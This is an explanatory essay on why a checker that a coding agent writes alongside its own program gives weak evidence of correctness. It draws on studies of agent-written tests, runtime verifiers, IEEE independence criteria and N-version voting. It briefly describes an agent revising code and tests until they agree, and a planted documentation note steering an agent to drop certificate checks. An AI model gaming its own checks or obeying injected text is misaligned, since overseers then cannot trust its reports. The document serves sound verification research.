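# Checking code generated at runtime with a verifier generated at runtime: why this is not independent verification

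## Programs and checkers written while a system runs

Software verification is checking whether a program meets its specification. People used to write the programs, and other people or long-established tools checked them. Both the program and the check existed for a while before anyone depended on them. AI coding agents can write a program, check it and put it to use within a few minutes.

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, writing files, running commands and reading the output until the task ends. During a task it can write a program and run it immediately. It can also write the tests, monitors or formal conditions that determine whether the program may run. Such agents are now common. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 128,018 active GitHub repositories, of which between 22 and 29 per cent showed traces of coding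 agents by February 2026. When the same process produces both the program and the check, the value of a pass depends on a property that safety engineers call independence, which they define fairly exactly.

### Terms, and an invented example

The generator is the model or agent that writes the program. The verifier is whatever accepts or rejects that program: a test suite, a monitor, a second model that reviews code, a static analyser (a tool that inspects code without running it) or a proof checker. A program or verifier is runtime-generated if a model writes it during the task that uses it, with no earlier review or record of use.

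The requirement is what the people responsible for a system need it to do. The specification is the written or formal statement of that need, and a verifier checks a program against it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) gives two conditions for successful development. Let R be the requirement, S the specification, W the assumptions about the environment and P the program. The first condition, S ∧ W ⊨ R, is that the specification and the assumptions together guarantee the requirement. The second, P ⊨ S, is that the program satisfies the specification, and this is the only condition a verifier checks.

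Every check also needs an oracle, the part that defines the correct result. A test that feeds 2 and 3 to an adding function needs an oracle to supply the expected answer, 5. A false oracle misstates the specification and therefore rejects correct behaviour. A verifier is sound if everything it accepts meets the specification. Test suites are rarely sound, because they try only a few of a vast number of possible inputs. A verifier's miss rate, the share of faulty programs it accepts, measures how far it falls short of soundness. A suite that accepts 5 of 20 faulty programs has a miss rate of 25 per cent.

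In a fictional case, a company tells an agent to delete customer records that have been inactive for 90 days. The agent writes a deletion program and a checker that rejects the run if any record proposed for deletion was active within those 90 days. Both programs count only logins as activity, but the company's rule also counts standing orders.

| Invented customer | Last login | Standing order | Company's rule | Program | Checker |
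|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 days ago | none | keep | keeps | accepts |
| B | 200 days ago | none | delete | deletes | accepts |
| C | 200 days ago | monthly | keep | deletes | accepts |

Customer C pays every month, but the program deleted the customer's record. Neither the program nor the checker has a bug in the ordinary sense. The date arithmetic is correct, and the checker examines every deletion. The checker is even sound if the specification is "no login for 90 days". But it misses this violation of the company's rule every time, and more test records would not help if their expected results came from the same reading of the word.

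### Tests from the same session as the code

The simplest case is a coding agent that writes a fix and then writes the tests for it. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed recorded runs of six models from late 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The benchmark grades the final fix with its own separate tests, and the agents could choose whether to write any. Claude Opus 4.5 created new test files on 83.6 per cent of the tasks and Kimi K2 Thinking on 97.6 per cent. GPT-5.2 did so on only 2.4 per cent, but it solved 71.8 per cent of the issues, compared with 63.4 per cent for Kimi.

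The files contained more print statements than assertions, which are statements that fail unless some condition holds. A print statement has no oracle. The model receives the printed value and continues according to whether it looks right, so the oracle is an expectation formed in the same context (the conversation, files and output available to the model) as the code. Chen and colleagues then reran four of the models with prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files. The number of solved issues changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant.

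Programmers still recommend asking a model to test its own fixes. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) includes advice from one who asks for tests right after each fix, in the same context, because the model then almost always finds problems. This may well work as a way to find bugs, but it doesn't follow that no bugs remain once the tests pass.

Agents also leave behind tests that others rely on. Milanese and colleagues compared 114,134 merged pull requests (proposed changes that developers review before accepting) across 391 Java repositories. For changes of equal size within the same repository, the odds of adding tests were about one and a half times as high when an agent took part. The odds of modifying existing tests were 0.70 to 0.76 times the human figure, and the odds of deleting them were 0.51 to 0.77 times. Old tests often record an earlier decision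 about what the program should do, and agents' changes lean towards new tests that don't carry such a record.

### State checks inside a plan

Computer-use agents operate desktop applications through the mouse, keyboard and command line. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns one recorded run of such an agent into a reusable script. The script can contain checks such as `stateSatisfies("menu shows Reload")`. For each check, a vision model receives the current screen and returns yes or no, and the script branches on the answer. The model that writes the script also chooses where these checks go and how to word them.

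Suh and colleagues also run a separate verifier before each action that changes the state of the computer. The verifier receives the task, the line of code, an explanation of the step, the current screen and a list of the steps already done. It outputs a single word, and the system blocks the action when the probability of "no" reaches a set threshold.

They contrast the check in the script with the verifier in three ways. The check runs only where the planner put it, while the verifier runs before every state-changing action. The check's condition is whatever the planner wrote for that plan, and improving it means rewriting the plan. The verifier has one fixed prompt with its own version history. The check returns only yes or no, but operators can tune the verifier's threshold on past runs.

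Because the verifier stays the same from plan to plan, operators can measure its miss rate. Suh and colleagues started correct scripts from unexpected screens, which produced 24 actions that the verifier should have blocked. It missed 17 of them with one model from the Qwen family and 6 with another. The stricter model also interrupted more correct runs, between 9.4 and 25 per cent, against at most 8.4 per cent for the lenient one. Twenty-four cases is a small sample and 17 misses is a poor result, but the operators know this and can change the model or the threshold. They have no such miss rate for a condition that occurs in only one plan.

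The maintained verifier is also not fully separate from the code it checks. Part of its evidence is generated text, because it takes its explanation of each step from comments in the generated script. In one set of scripts, 99.9 per cent of the checked actions had no usable comment, so for the evaluation another model wrote comments stating what each step was for.

### Regenerated code and generated policies

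In systems programming, the whole implementation can be temporary. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a line of work in which engineers maintain the specification and a model writes a new implementation for each deployment, fitted to its hardware and workload. Its examples are file systems checked with tests derived from the specification, distributed protocols with machine-checked proofs, and database engines built for one set of queries. When a defect turns up, the model regenerates the code rather than patching it. These projects mostly establish trust by running the result and regenerating it if it fails, which works as long as a wrong result does no lasting harm. Regenerated device drivers are a harder case than database queries, which can be rerun, because a driver's writes to hardware can't be undone.

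*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) moves generation earlier, to before the agent acts. A user states a safety rule in ordinary language, such as that the agent may not send email outside the company. A language model uses this rule and a description of the agent to write a policy, a Python function that allows or denies an action. A language model also writes constraints, which are preconditions that must hold before the function runs and postconditions that must hold afterwards.

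The policy then goes through three stages of refinement. A validation stage lists ambiguities for the user to settle. A testing stage generates unit tests and revises the policy until they pass or the attempts run out. Then Nagini, an existing program verifier for Python, tries to prove {C_pre} p {C_post}, meaning that if the preconditions hold when policy p starts, the postconditions hold when it ends. If the proof fails, the resulting error trace or counterexample goes back to the model for another attempt, up to a limit. Once the policy is in use, the system intercepts each action the agent proposes, a language model extracts the policy's arguments from the agent's text, and the function returns its decision.

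On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, attacks against an undefended agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 51.9 per cent of the time on average. With VeriGuard, no attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 63.3 per cent of its legitimate tasks. A simpler guard, which asked a model whether each action broke the policy, also stopped every attack but reduced task completion to 40.2 per cent. VeriGuard's measured advantage over the simpler guard on this benchmark is therefore higher task completion.

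Nagini is not generated at runtime, and its part of the verification is strong. The constraints are weaker because a language model writes them from the same request as the policy. Miculicich and colleagues name as a main limitation that the proof is only as good as the user's own check that the constraints match the intent. Suppose the company in the fictional case had asked for a policy that protects active customers. If both the function and the constraints took "active" to mean "has logged in", the proof would succeed even if the company meant something else. Someone might have noticed this at the validation stage, provided the list of ambiguities included the meaning of "active" and a person was there to answer. VeriGuard also has an autonomous mode for when no user is available, in which a module picks the most plausible interpretation by itself.

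### What runtime generation takes away

A checker that engineers wrote last year has usually been read by someone other than its author, but one that an agent has just written has not. Review can still miss problems. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-executed 30 performance fixes that coding agents had written and projects had already accepted. Eighteen delivered the improvement, nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower, and nearly half changed its behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. The accompanying tests could not have distinguished a real improvement from a missing one. People could at least inspect those tests before the merge, but they have no such opportunity when an agent writes a checker and acts on its result in the same task.

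A verifier generated at runtime also has no record of use. IEEE 1012, the verification and validation standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, requires checkers who share a tool with developers to test the tool first, in case its errors mask errors in the software (IEEE, 2005). Off-the-shelf tools with an extensive history of use are exempt, which would cover a compiler that thousands of projects have relied on for a decade. By this reasoning, a runtime-generated verifier needs a test of its own because it has no such history.

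A standard way to test a verifier is to break the program on purpose and see whether the verifier detects the fault. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, grades agent-written tests partly this way. But the method takes time and extra runs, so an agent that writes a checker to get on with its task has a reason to skip this test.

Errors in checking machinery can also be mundane. In a study by Sion and April, the program that ran the tests called every test function without arguments. Tests that needed arguments therefore crashed on every program, including correct ones, and made up 282 of the 323 verifier tests that they had counted as invalid. They found the defect only after the experiment had finished, with the help of a coding agent's reply that its program was fine and the tests were not. This error made the checks too strict, which can prompt complaints like the agent's,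 but an error that made them too lenient could let faulty programs pass without prompting any.

### Independence as IEEE 1012 defines it

According to the current edition of the IEEE standard (2025), verification and validation determine whether a product conforms to its requirements and whether it satisfies its intended use. The 2004 edition defines independent verification and validation by three parameters.

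Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own tools, or test any they share with the developers. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation does the checking. It chooses what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers don't control the budget for checking, so they can't stop an unwelcome investigation by diverting its funds.

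NASA's guidance on independent verification, *SWE-141*, uses the same three kinds of independence and requires independent verification for human spaceflight and for projects that cost over a billion dollars. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) uses the term "embedded" for checking in which the checkers work beside the developers, share their checklists and report to the same managers. Embedded checking has none of the three kinds of independence, and any detachment comes from the diligence and integrity of the people involved.

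Agents have no departments or budgets, so Sion and April adapt the criteria for independence. In their version, a verifier is technically independent if it does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or artifacts; it may also run on a different model. It is managerially independent if the builder's control loop does not start, configure or stop it. They replace financial independence with a criterion about incentives, which requires that the verifier's objective not depend on the builder's success.

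By these measures, the customer-records checker falls short of even the embedded arrangement, where the checkers are at least supposed to be different people from the developers. The agent wrote the checker in the same context as the deletion program, decided when to run it, and needed it to pass to finish the task. Someone new to the instruction would have had to decide what "inactive" means, and might have looked up the rule. The checker used the meaning the agent had already chosen, so the program's fault and the checker's failure to detect it had the same cause.

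## Why a pass from a generated verifier is weak evidence

The customer-records case is invented, so it can't show how often one misreading causes errors in both a program and its verifier, or how much this should lower confidence in a pass. How much to lower confidence depends on what the generator and the verifier have in common, and on how often the same cause makes the generator err and the verifier miss the error.

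### What a generator and its verifier can share

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) considers software pipelines in which related models write the code, defend it and attack it to find its weaknesses. Ghanem calls everything upstream that shapes a model's errors the "generative substrate" and divides it into six dimensions. Two roles can overlap to different degrees on each dimension.

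| Dimension | What two roles may share | What tends to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Training text and code | The same idea of normal code, and the same exposure to poisoned data |
| Model lineage | Base weights, or a common teacher model | Similar errors, and weakness to the same adversarial inputs |
| Training procedure and vendor | Fine-tuning data and evaluation suites | A bias towards the model's own output when it acts as judge |
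| Toolchain and context | Prompts, retrieved documents, agent software | One injected instruction or configuration error affects every role |
| Verification method | Learned judgement, as opposed to a deterministic tool or a proof | Blind spots in common |
| Basis of the oracle | The model's expectation, a written specification or the requirement itself | Errors in the specification pass every check against it |

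A verifier that an agent writes in the same session as the program shares almost all of this with the generator. Both have the same weights, training and context, and the oracle is the model's own expectation. The method may differ, since running a test is deterministic, but the model still chose the inputs and the expected results. Switching to another vendor's model makes less difference than it seems to. According to Ghanem, it addresses the third dimension and part of the second, while much of the training data stays the same.

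Context is the easiest of these to isolate, because an experimenter can keep the model and the task fixed and change only the text the model is given. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) did this in *On the risk of coding before testing*, using five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and three sets of Python tasks. Each model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers discarded the correct programs and those with obvious faults, then kept the hardest remaining case for each task. The same model then wrote tests, either in the session that already contained the faulty program or in a new session with only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written in the new session detected about 25 per cent of the faults, compared with about 14 per cent for tests written in the shared session.

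Both figures are low partly because the researchers selected hard faults, but the gap between them is more informative. When a model had both the description and the program, its tests detected hardly more faults than when it had the program alone, which suggests that it took its expected results from the code. The weaker suites weren't smaller or less thorough. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when prompted to question and revise its first attempt with the code in view, but they still detected fewer faults than tests written from the description alone. Suites written from the description often detected the faulty behaviour most despite triggering it least. Konstantinou and colleagues did not measure the correctness of the oracles directly, but this pattern suggests that the weaker suites' tests triggered the fault and expected the wrong answer.

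The context can also contain text that an outsider controls. Suppose a library's documentation page contains a planted note that certificate checks are obsolete. An agent that accepts the note may write a program without the check and a verifier that doesn't test for it. Poisoned training data can do the same on a larger scale because, as Ghanem points out, every model trained on the corpus inherits the error. Either way, the attacker needs only one attack, rather than the two that properly separate checks would require.

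A model in a new session loses the earlier context but has the same weights. Ghanem proposes that a model produces a characteristic flaw because it treats the flawed pattern as normal, which also makes it unlikely to flag the pattern later. Results from outside programming fit this. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, even in a fresh context with the source hidden. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine reasoning and knowledge benchmarks and found that checking helped least when a model checked its own answers. Different models' errors overlap too. On one leaderboard, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, according to an analysis cited in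 *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026).

Ghanem's six dimensions leave out the goal of finishing the task, which Sion and April's criterion about incentives does cover. An agent with that goal can revise its program and its tests until they agree, regardless of which was wrong. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) divides independence into model, context, criterion and responsibility, but leaves open which of these reduces common failures.

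### Agreement shows consistency, not correctness

Two checks can rely on the same interpretation of the task even if they don't share a model or a session. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a human-written pipeline that compares two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. Its final gate computed each of seven counts twice, once in Python from the source files and once with database queries over a graph of 2.3 million facts, and reported an error if any pair of results differed. All seven pairs matched, but three of the counts were wrong.

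The largest error was in the number of objects that one catalogue lists as still in orbit and the other as gone. Both computations gave 932, but Rovai's later reference figure is 220. One catalogue gives each record a status code for the event that ended a phase of the object's flight. The pipeline treated a short list of codes as "gone" and every other code as "still in orbit". The record for the Gemini 8 spacecraft ends with a docking, so the pipeline counted it as in orbit and reported a conflict with the other catalogue, which recorded its landing. The Python program and the script that built the graph imported the list of codes from the same file, so they would always interpret a status code the same way, even though they differed in language, data structure and tools.

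Rovai then tested whether a model would write a better second check, giving three Claude models the faulty code and asking for another computation of the count. Some prompts asked for an independent one, some forbade shared code, and some supplied the catalogue's own definitions of the codes. Of the 75 resulting programs, 72 returned 932, including 29 of the 30 written with the definitions. Only one of the 75 would have exposed the defect, because it stopped and listed the codes it had not classified. Another had a comment that it derived its categories "straight from the phase documentation", yet it still returned 932. A human reviewer would have had trouble spotting the problem, since the programs had new names, new code and comments citing the source. The test covered only one task and one family of models, and the models had no tools for looking anything up.

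Sion and April describe a generator that forms an interpretation Ŝ of the specification S, then derives both the program P and its tests from Ŝ. If it does both competently, the program passes whether or not Ŝ matches S. The pass is evidence that the program satisfies the interpretation (P ⊨ Ŝ), but correct development requires that it satisfy the specification (P ⊨ S).

Evidence favours a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the code is clean and the only doubt is whether Ŝ matches S. A pass is then about equally likely whether or not they match, so it should leave that doubt unchanged.

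The code under test can itself mislead the model writing the verifier about what the code should do. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, define a misguided test as one that passes on a buggy program and fails on the repaired version. In their example, a Java method should treat two text objects as equal when they contain the same characters, but the buggy version returned false if the objects were of different types. A model that had this version in its prompt wrote a test asserting that false was correct.

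Misguided tests are the minority, however. Zhao and colleagues found that most tests that passed on the buggy code also passed on the repaired code. These tests make no false assertions, but they don't reach the bug, so a pass gives no information about it.

### How shared causes raise the escape rate

Engineers met an earlier form of this problem in N-version programming, which runs several separately written programs and takes the majority result. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked when such programs would fail independently. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. A program chosen at random fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs that occur in use. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so the overall probability that they fail together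 is

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the product of their average failure probabilities. Eckhardt and Lee's model adds the variance of the failure probability across inputs. This variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which they thought unlikely in most applications. Failures can therefore be rare and still far from independent.

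They illustrate the point with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The conditions are equally likely, and the same one applies to both coins. Each coin then lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent, although neither coin affects the other. The discrepancy can become very large when failures are rare. With one distribution that Eckhardt and Lee assumed for illustration, a majority vote needed seventeen programs to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, whereas the calculation assuming independence gave five.

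Later work applied closely related models to methods of finding faults in a single program. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed that the value of a combination depends on how well each method works and on the dependence between them. Ghanem carries the model over to a generator and a verifier, which need two functions instead of one. For a task x, let b(x) be the probability that the generator makes a fault, and t(x) the probability that the verifier misses a fault that is present. Suppose also that the two events are independent once the task is fixed. A fault then escapes on task x with probability b(x)·t(x), and the escape rate over all tasks is E[b·t]. By definition, Cov(b, t) = E[b·t] − E[b]·E[t], which rearranges to

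E[b·t] = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Multiplying the overall fault rate by the overall miss rate gives only the first term and leaves out the covariance. The covariance is positive if the verifier tends to miss faults on the same tasks where the generator tends to make them. It can also be negative. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller (1989) with showing that deliberately different methods can fail together less often than independent ones would, for example when one is strong where the other is weak. There is no particular reason to expect a negative covariance when an agent writes a checker from its own reading of the task.

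In a hypothetical case, 90 per cent of tasks are easy. On these, the generator writes faulty code 1 per cent of the time, and the verifier misses 5 per cent of the faults. On the other 10 per cent of tasks, the generator writes faulty code 50 per cent of the time, and the verifier misses 80 per cent of the faults. The verifier never rejects a correct program.

| Invented case: 100,000 programs | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
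|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Faulty | 900 | 5,000 | 5,900 |
| Faulty and accepted | 45 | 4,000 | 4,045 |
| Chance of a fault before the check | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Chance of a fault after a pass | 0.05% | 44% | 4.1% |

The overall fault rate is 5.9 per cent. The overall miss rate is 12.5 per cent, the average of 5 and 80 per cent weighted by how common each kind of task is. The product of the two rates is 0.74 per cent, but 4.05 per cent of programs are faulty and pass the verifier. The remaining 3.31 percentage points are the covariance between the two rates across tasks.

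The verifier passes all 94,100 correct programs and 4,045 faulty ones, so a program that passes has a 4.1 per cent chance of being faulty (4,045 out of 98,145). Under independence, the chance would have been 0.8 per cent. If the verifier also rejected a tenth of the correct programs, the chance would rise to about 4.6 per cent, because fewer correct programs would pass.

Averaging the two kinds of task obscures a large difference between them. A pass on an easy task cuts the chance of a fault by a factor of twenty. A pass on a hard task cuts it only from 50 to 44 per cent, which hardly justifies running the check. Someone who could tell in advance which tasks were hard would trust a pass on those tasks much less, but an agent usually reports only that the tests passed.

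Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, ρ, is the observed escape rate divided by the product of the fault rate and the miss rate. The miss rate must be measured on faults seeded independently of the generator. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the generator and verifier fail together more often than they would if they were independent. In the invented case, ρ is about 5.5, which is also the verifier's miss rate on the generator's own faults (69 per cent) divided by its miss rate on faults seeded evenly across the tasks (12.5 per cent).

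Assuming independence within each task makes a verifier from the same session look better than it is. An agent may misread a task on one attempt and write both the code and the tests to match that misreading, but read the same task correctly on another attempt. This adds another term to the escape rate, the average covariance within tasks. The experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues suggests that this term is not zero. The miss rate was about 86 per cent in the shared session and 75 per cent in the new one, and difficulty can't explain the gap because both conditions used the same tasks and faulty programs.

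Related measurements also show shared failures. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), for example, programs written by agents failed together on 429 inputs, where independence predicted about 115. Ghanem reports no new experiment, and calls it a hypothesis that models fail together across building, defending and testing, because nobody has yet tested all three roles together. For a generator and a learned verifier with the same substrate, Ghanem predicts that the ratio of observed joint failures to those expected under independence will be above 1 for faults that affect security. Measured ratios indistinguishable from 1 across the classes of fault would refute the prediction.

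### A miss rate that nobody has measured

The formula requires numbers that are available for the maintained screen verifier described earlier but not for a one-off verifier. A one-off verifier exists for one task, checks one program or a few revisions of it, and is then discarded.

Han (2026) argues in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that a verifier's miss rate must be measured on the generator's own errors, because a verifier can be excellent on random errors and poor on those. In the invented case, a team that seeded faults evenly would measure a miss rate of 12.5 per cent and believe it had a good verifier. Breaking the program on purpose has the same limitation. It can show that a test suite is weak, but a suite that catches every planted fault may still contain the same misreading as the original program.

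Coverage, the proportion of the code that the tests run, is easy to compute but no better as a substitute, because a test can run a faulty line and assert the faulty result. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) examined tests that models had generated from buggy code, and concluded that coverage of such code doesn't necessarily indicate whether the tests will detect the bug.

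A team could instead measure the process that writes the verifiers. It would have the model write programs and checkers for many tasks with known answers, count the escaped faults and compute ρ. Ghanem proposes much the same procedure, with a separate ratio for each class of fault and a new measurement whenever either model changes. This would be far better than no measurement, but it gives an average over many verifiers, and the one in use may be much worse than average on the task at hand. The known tasks also have to resemble the real ones, including the ambiguities that cause misreadings. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) noted in *Modeling software design diversity* that assessing the actual dependence between program versions is hard, even for software that stays in use long enough for someone to study it.

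Running the check several times is also a poor substitute for independent verification. Han models a series of checks that must all accept a program. The first check removes the faults that are easy to notice, so the second faces mostly faults that this kind of verifier tends to accept. In Han's example, an answer has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, each check on its own misses 30 per cent of errors, and the checks are moderately correlated. After five passes, 0.24 per cent of accepted answers would be wrong if the checks were independent, but the correlated model gives 4.7 per cent.

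Similarly, in the invented case, if each repeat is a new attempt with the same miss rates, five passes leave a 1.7 per cent chance of a fault, while the independence calculation gives about two in a million. Some faults may also come from a misreading that every repeat shares. If one in five of the faults on hard tasks came from such a misreading, no number of repeats could bring the chance of a fault below about 1 per cent.

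### Two objections

Human teams, like models, make the same mistakes as one another. Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written independently from one specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem accepts this result. The relevant quantity is the covariance between a particular generator and a particular verifier. Ghanem expects it to be lower between a model and a person than between two related models, because people learn from different data by a different process.

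Ghanem's evidence for this is indirect, because it concerns altered inputs that reliably fool learned classifiers but affect people much less, rather than code review. Ghanem also concedes that a person who reads the model's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, so the objection holds against anyone who treats human review as independent by definition. It doesn't make the generated verifier independent, because correlation among people doesn't justify multiplying two rates that belong to the same model. A program and a checker generated in one session also start from the same record of reasoning, while even two programmers who learned from the same textbook don't start with such a record of each other's reasoning.

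The other objection, that a correlated check still catches faults, is correct. In the invented case, the verifier stops 1,855 of the 5,900 faulty programs, nearly a third. A rejection is also stronger evidence than a pass in this case, because the verifier never rejects correct code.

Sion and April's experiment gives this objection some support. They gave a strong model precise specifications for three small services, and its programs were correct in all 15 runs, with no sign of a misreading shared between code and tests. The model's own tests caught 85 per cent of the 46 faults that the services' authors had seeded. The missed faults involved subtle interactions that the model had implemented correctly but never tested. This is a good result for self-written tests, but it supplies only one of the two miss rates in Ghanem's ratio. The other could not be measured because the model made no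 faults of its own.

A correlated check is therefore worth running, but assuming independence overstates how much a pass shows. Suppose a company lets an agent run a program only when the chance of a fault is below 1 per cent. With the invented rates, someone who assumes independence calculates a 0.8 per cent chance after a pass and lets the program run, but the actual chance is 4.1 per cent.

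## Whether fresh contexts, different models and voting restore independence

A program and its verifier may fail together because they share a session, a model or a reading of the task. One remedy is to have a new session or another company's model write the tests. Another is to have several agents each write the whole program, then choose among the results by vote. People usually propose these remedies first because they take little human time, though they need more computing. Engineers developed the second method long before language models, to keep systems running despite software faults, and they have argued since the 1980s about how well it works.

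### Several programs and a vote

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, in the hope that they make different mistakes and the correct programs outvote a faulty one. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million (3 × 0.001²). With more versions, a majority fails together even less often.

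Some systems run two programs and stop when their outputs differ. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two such systems. The Airbus A310 compared two programs that controlled its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the signals red if the results differed. An agent that checks its program against a second implementation relies on the same principle, since a fault goes undetected only if both programs give the same wrong result.

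Supporters also argued that a second version reduced the work of testing. A team could run both versions on a huge number of inputs and accept every result on which the versions agreed, without having to work out the right answers. One proposal was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists, on the theory that the vote would make up for their poor quality. These arguments depended on two programs rarely containing the same fault.

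The other obstacle was the cost of several development teams. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) says this cost kept the method in a few high-assurance fields. A coding agent can write a small program many times at low cost, so the only remaining obstacle is the assumption of independence.

The best theoretical argument for separation is in Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Eckhardt and Lee had assumed that the teams work separately but otherwise as they please. Littlewood and Miller let the teams use different methods, and found that the resulting programs can in theory fail together less often than independent ones would.

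Two different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In an invented example, half of a program's inputs test its geometry and half test its timing. Method A fails on 2 per cent of the geometry inputs and never on timing, and method B does the reverse. Each method fails on 1 per cent of all inputs, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in ten thousand. They never fail together, because they fail on different kinds of input, which makes the covariance between their failure rates negative.

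*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* distinguishes forced diversity, which a higher design authority imposes on the teams, from the diversity that arises when each team makes its own design choices. With agents, giving the same task to three different models is closer to the second kind.

### The missile program, by students and by agents

Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and it had to pass 200 random test cases to be included in the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

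Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas their individual failure rates would imply about 126 if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the 45 faults found involved two or more programs, and programs from different universities shared faults. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in arithmetic of limited precision.

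Knight and Leveson offered two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and when asked, the students named much the same parts as difficult. Testing may also remove mistakes that only one person makes and leave behind misconceptions that many people share. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it fails. Some of the method's proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work.

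Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models in all, and asked for one program per model in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases and were then tested on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

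The agents' programs had 429 coincident failures, 3.7 times the 115 expected if they failed independently. That ratio is well below the students' figure of about ten, but the failure count includes an input only once, however many programs fail on it, and the agents' failures were more alike than the students'. Among the 21 programs that failed at all, 121 of the 210 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the language or the agent system didn't prevent this, since 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs and 87 of the 158 cross-system pairs matched exactly.

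Most of the overlap came from one geometric error. Two of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points lie nearly in a line. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through them has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would report that they don't fit in a circle of radius 6. The specification is unambiguous on this point, but the models used the more familiar formula.

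A smaller group of failures comes from the specification, which is ambiguous about whether a program should compare the interior angle or its complement. The two give different answers in borderline cases under the limited-precision comparison that the task requires. This problem is similar to the students' trouble with cosines.

### What the vote removed

Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs from the 48. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. 68 per cent of the groups had no failures, compared with 56 per cent of the single programs. They conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful in practice even though the failures are not independent.

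However, the averages overstate the benefit of voting. A single bad program caused more than half of the failures, and without it the other 47 programs average about 173 failures each. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting one program that a longer acceptance test would probably have rejected. Voting cut the worst case from 10,469 failures to 419, but it made hardly any difference at the 95th percentile, with 429 failures for single programs and 419 for groups.

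A group still fails on 419 inputs when two of its programs share the mistake. The failing groups failed on about 416 inputs on average, so nearly all of them must have failed on almost the full set. Eighteen of the 48 programs had between 100 and 1,000 failures. If all eighteen had the same fault, 31.3 per cent of the groups would contain at least two of them and lose the vote, which is close to the 31.5 per cent that did fail. A single program picked at random would have had a 37.5 per cent chance of containing the fault, so voting reduced the risk only slightly. Groups of five would reduce it to about 27 per cent. If more than half of the programs had shared the fault, voting would have increased the risk.

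Stopping on disagreement handles this kind of fault better than voting does. On the same assumption, only 13.6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs would have the mistake in both members. Any pair with the mistake in only one member would disagree, and the system would stop. Stopping may be acceptable for an agent that can ask a person, but not for an aircraft in flight.

This experiment used one specification and one program for each combination of agent system, model and language. The specification has been public since the 1980s, so some of the models may have been trained on it or on solutions to it. The experiment shows how a shared fault defeats a vote, but it can't show how common such faults are.

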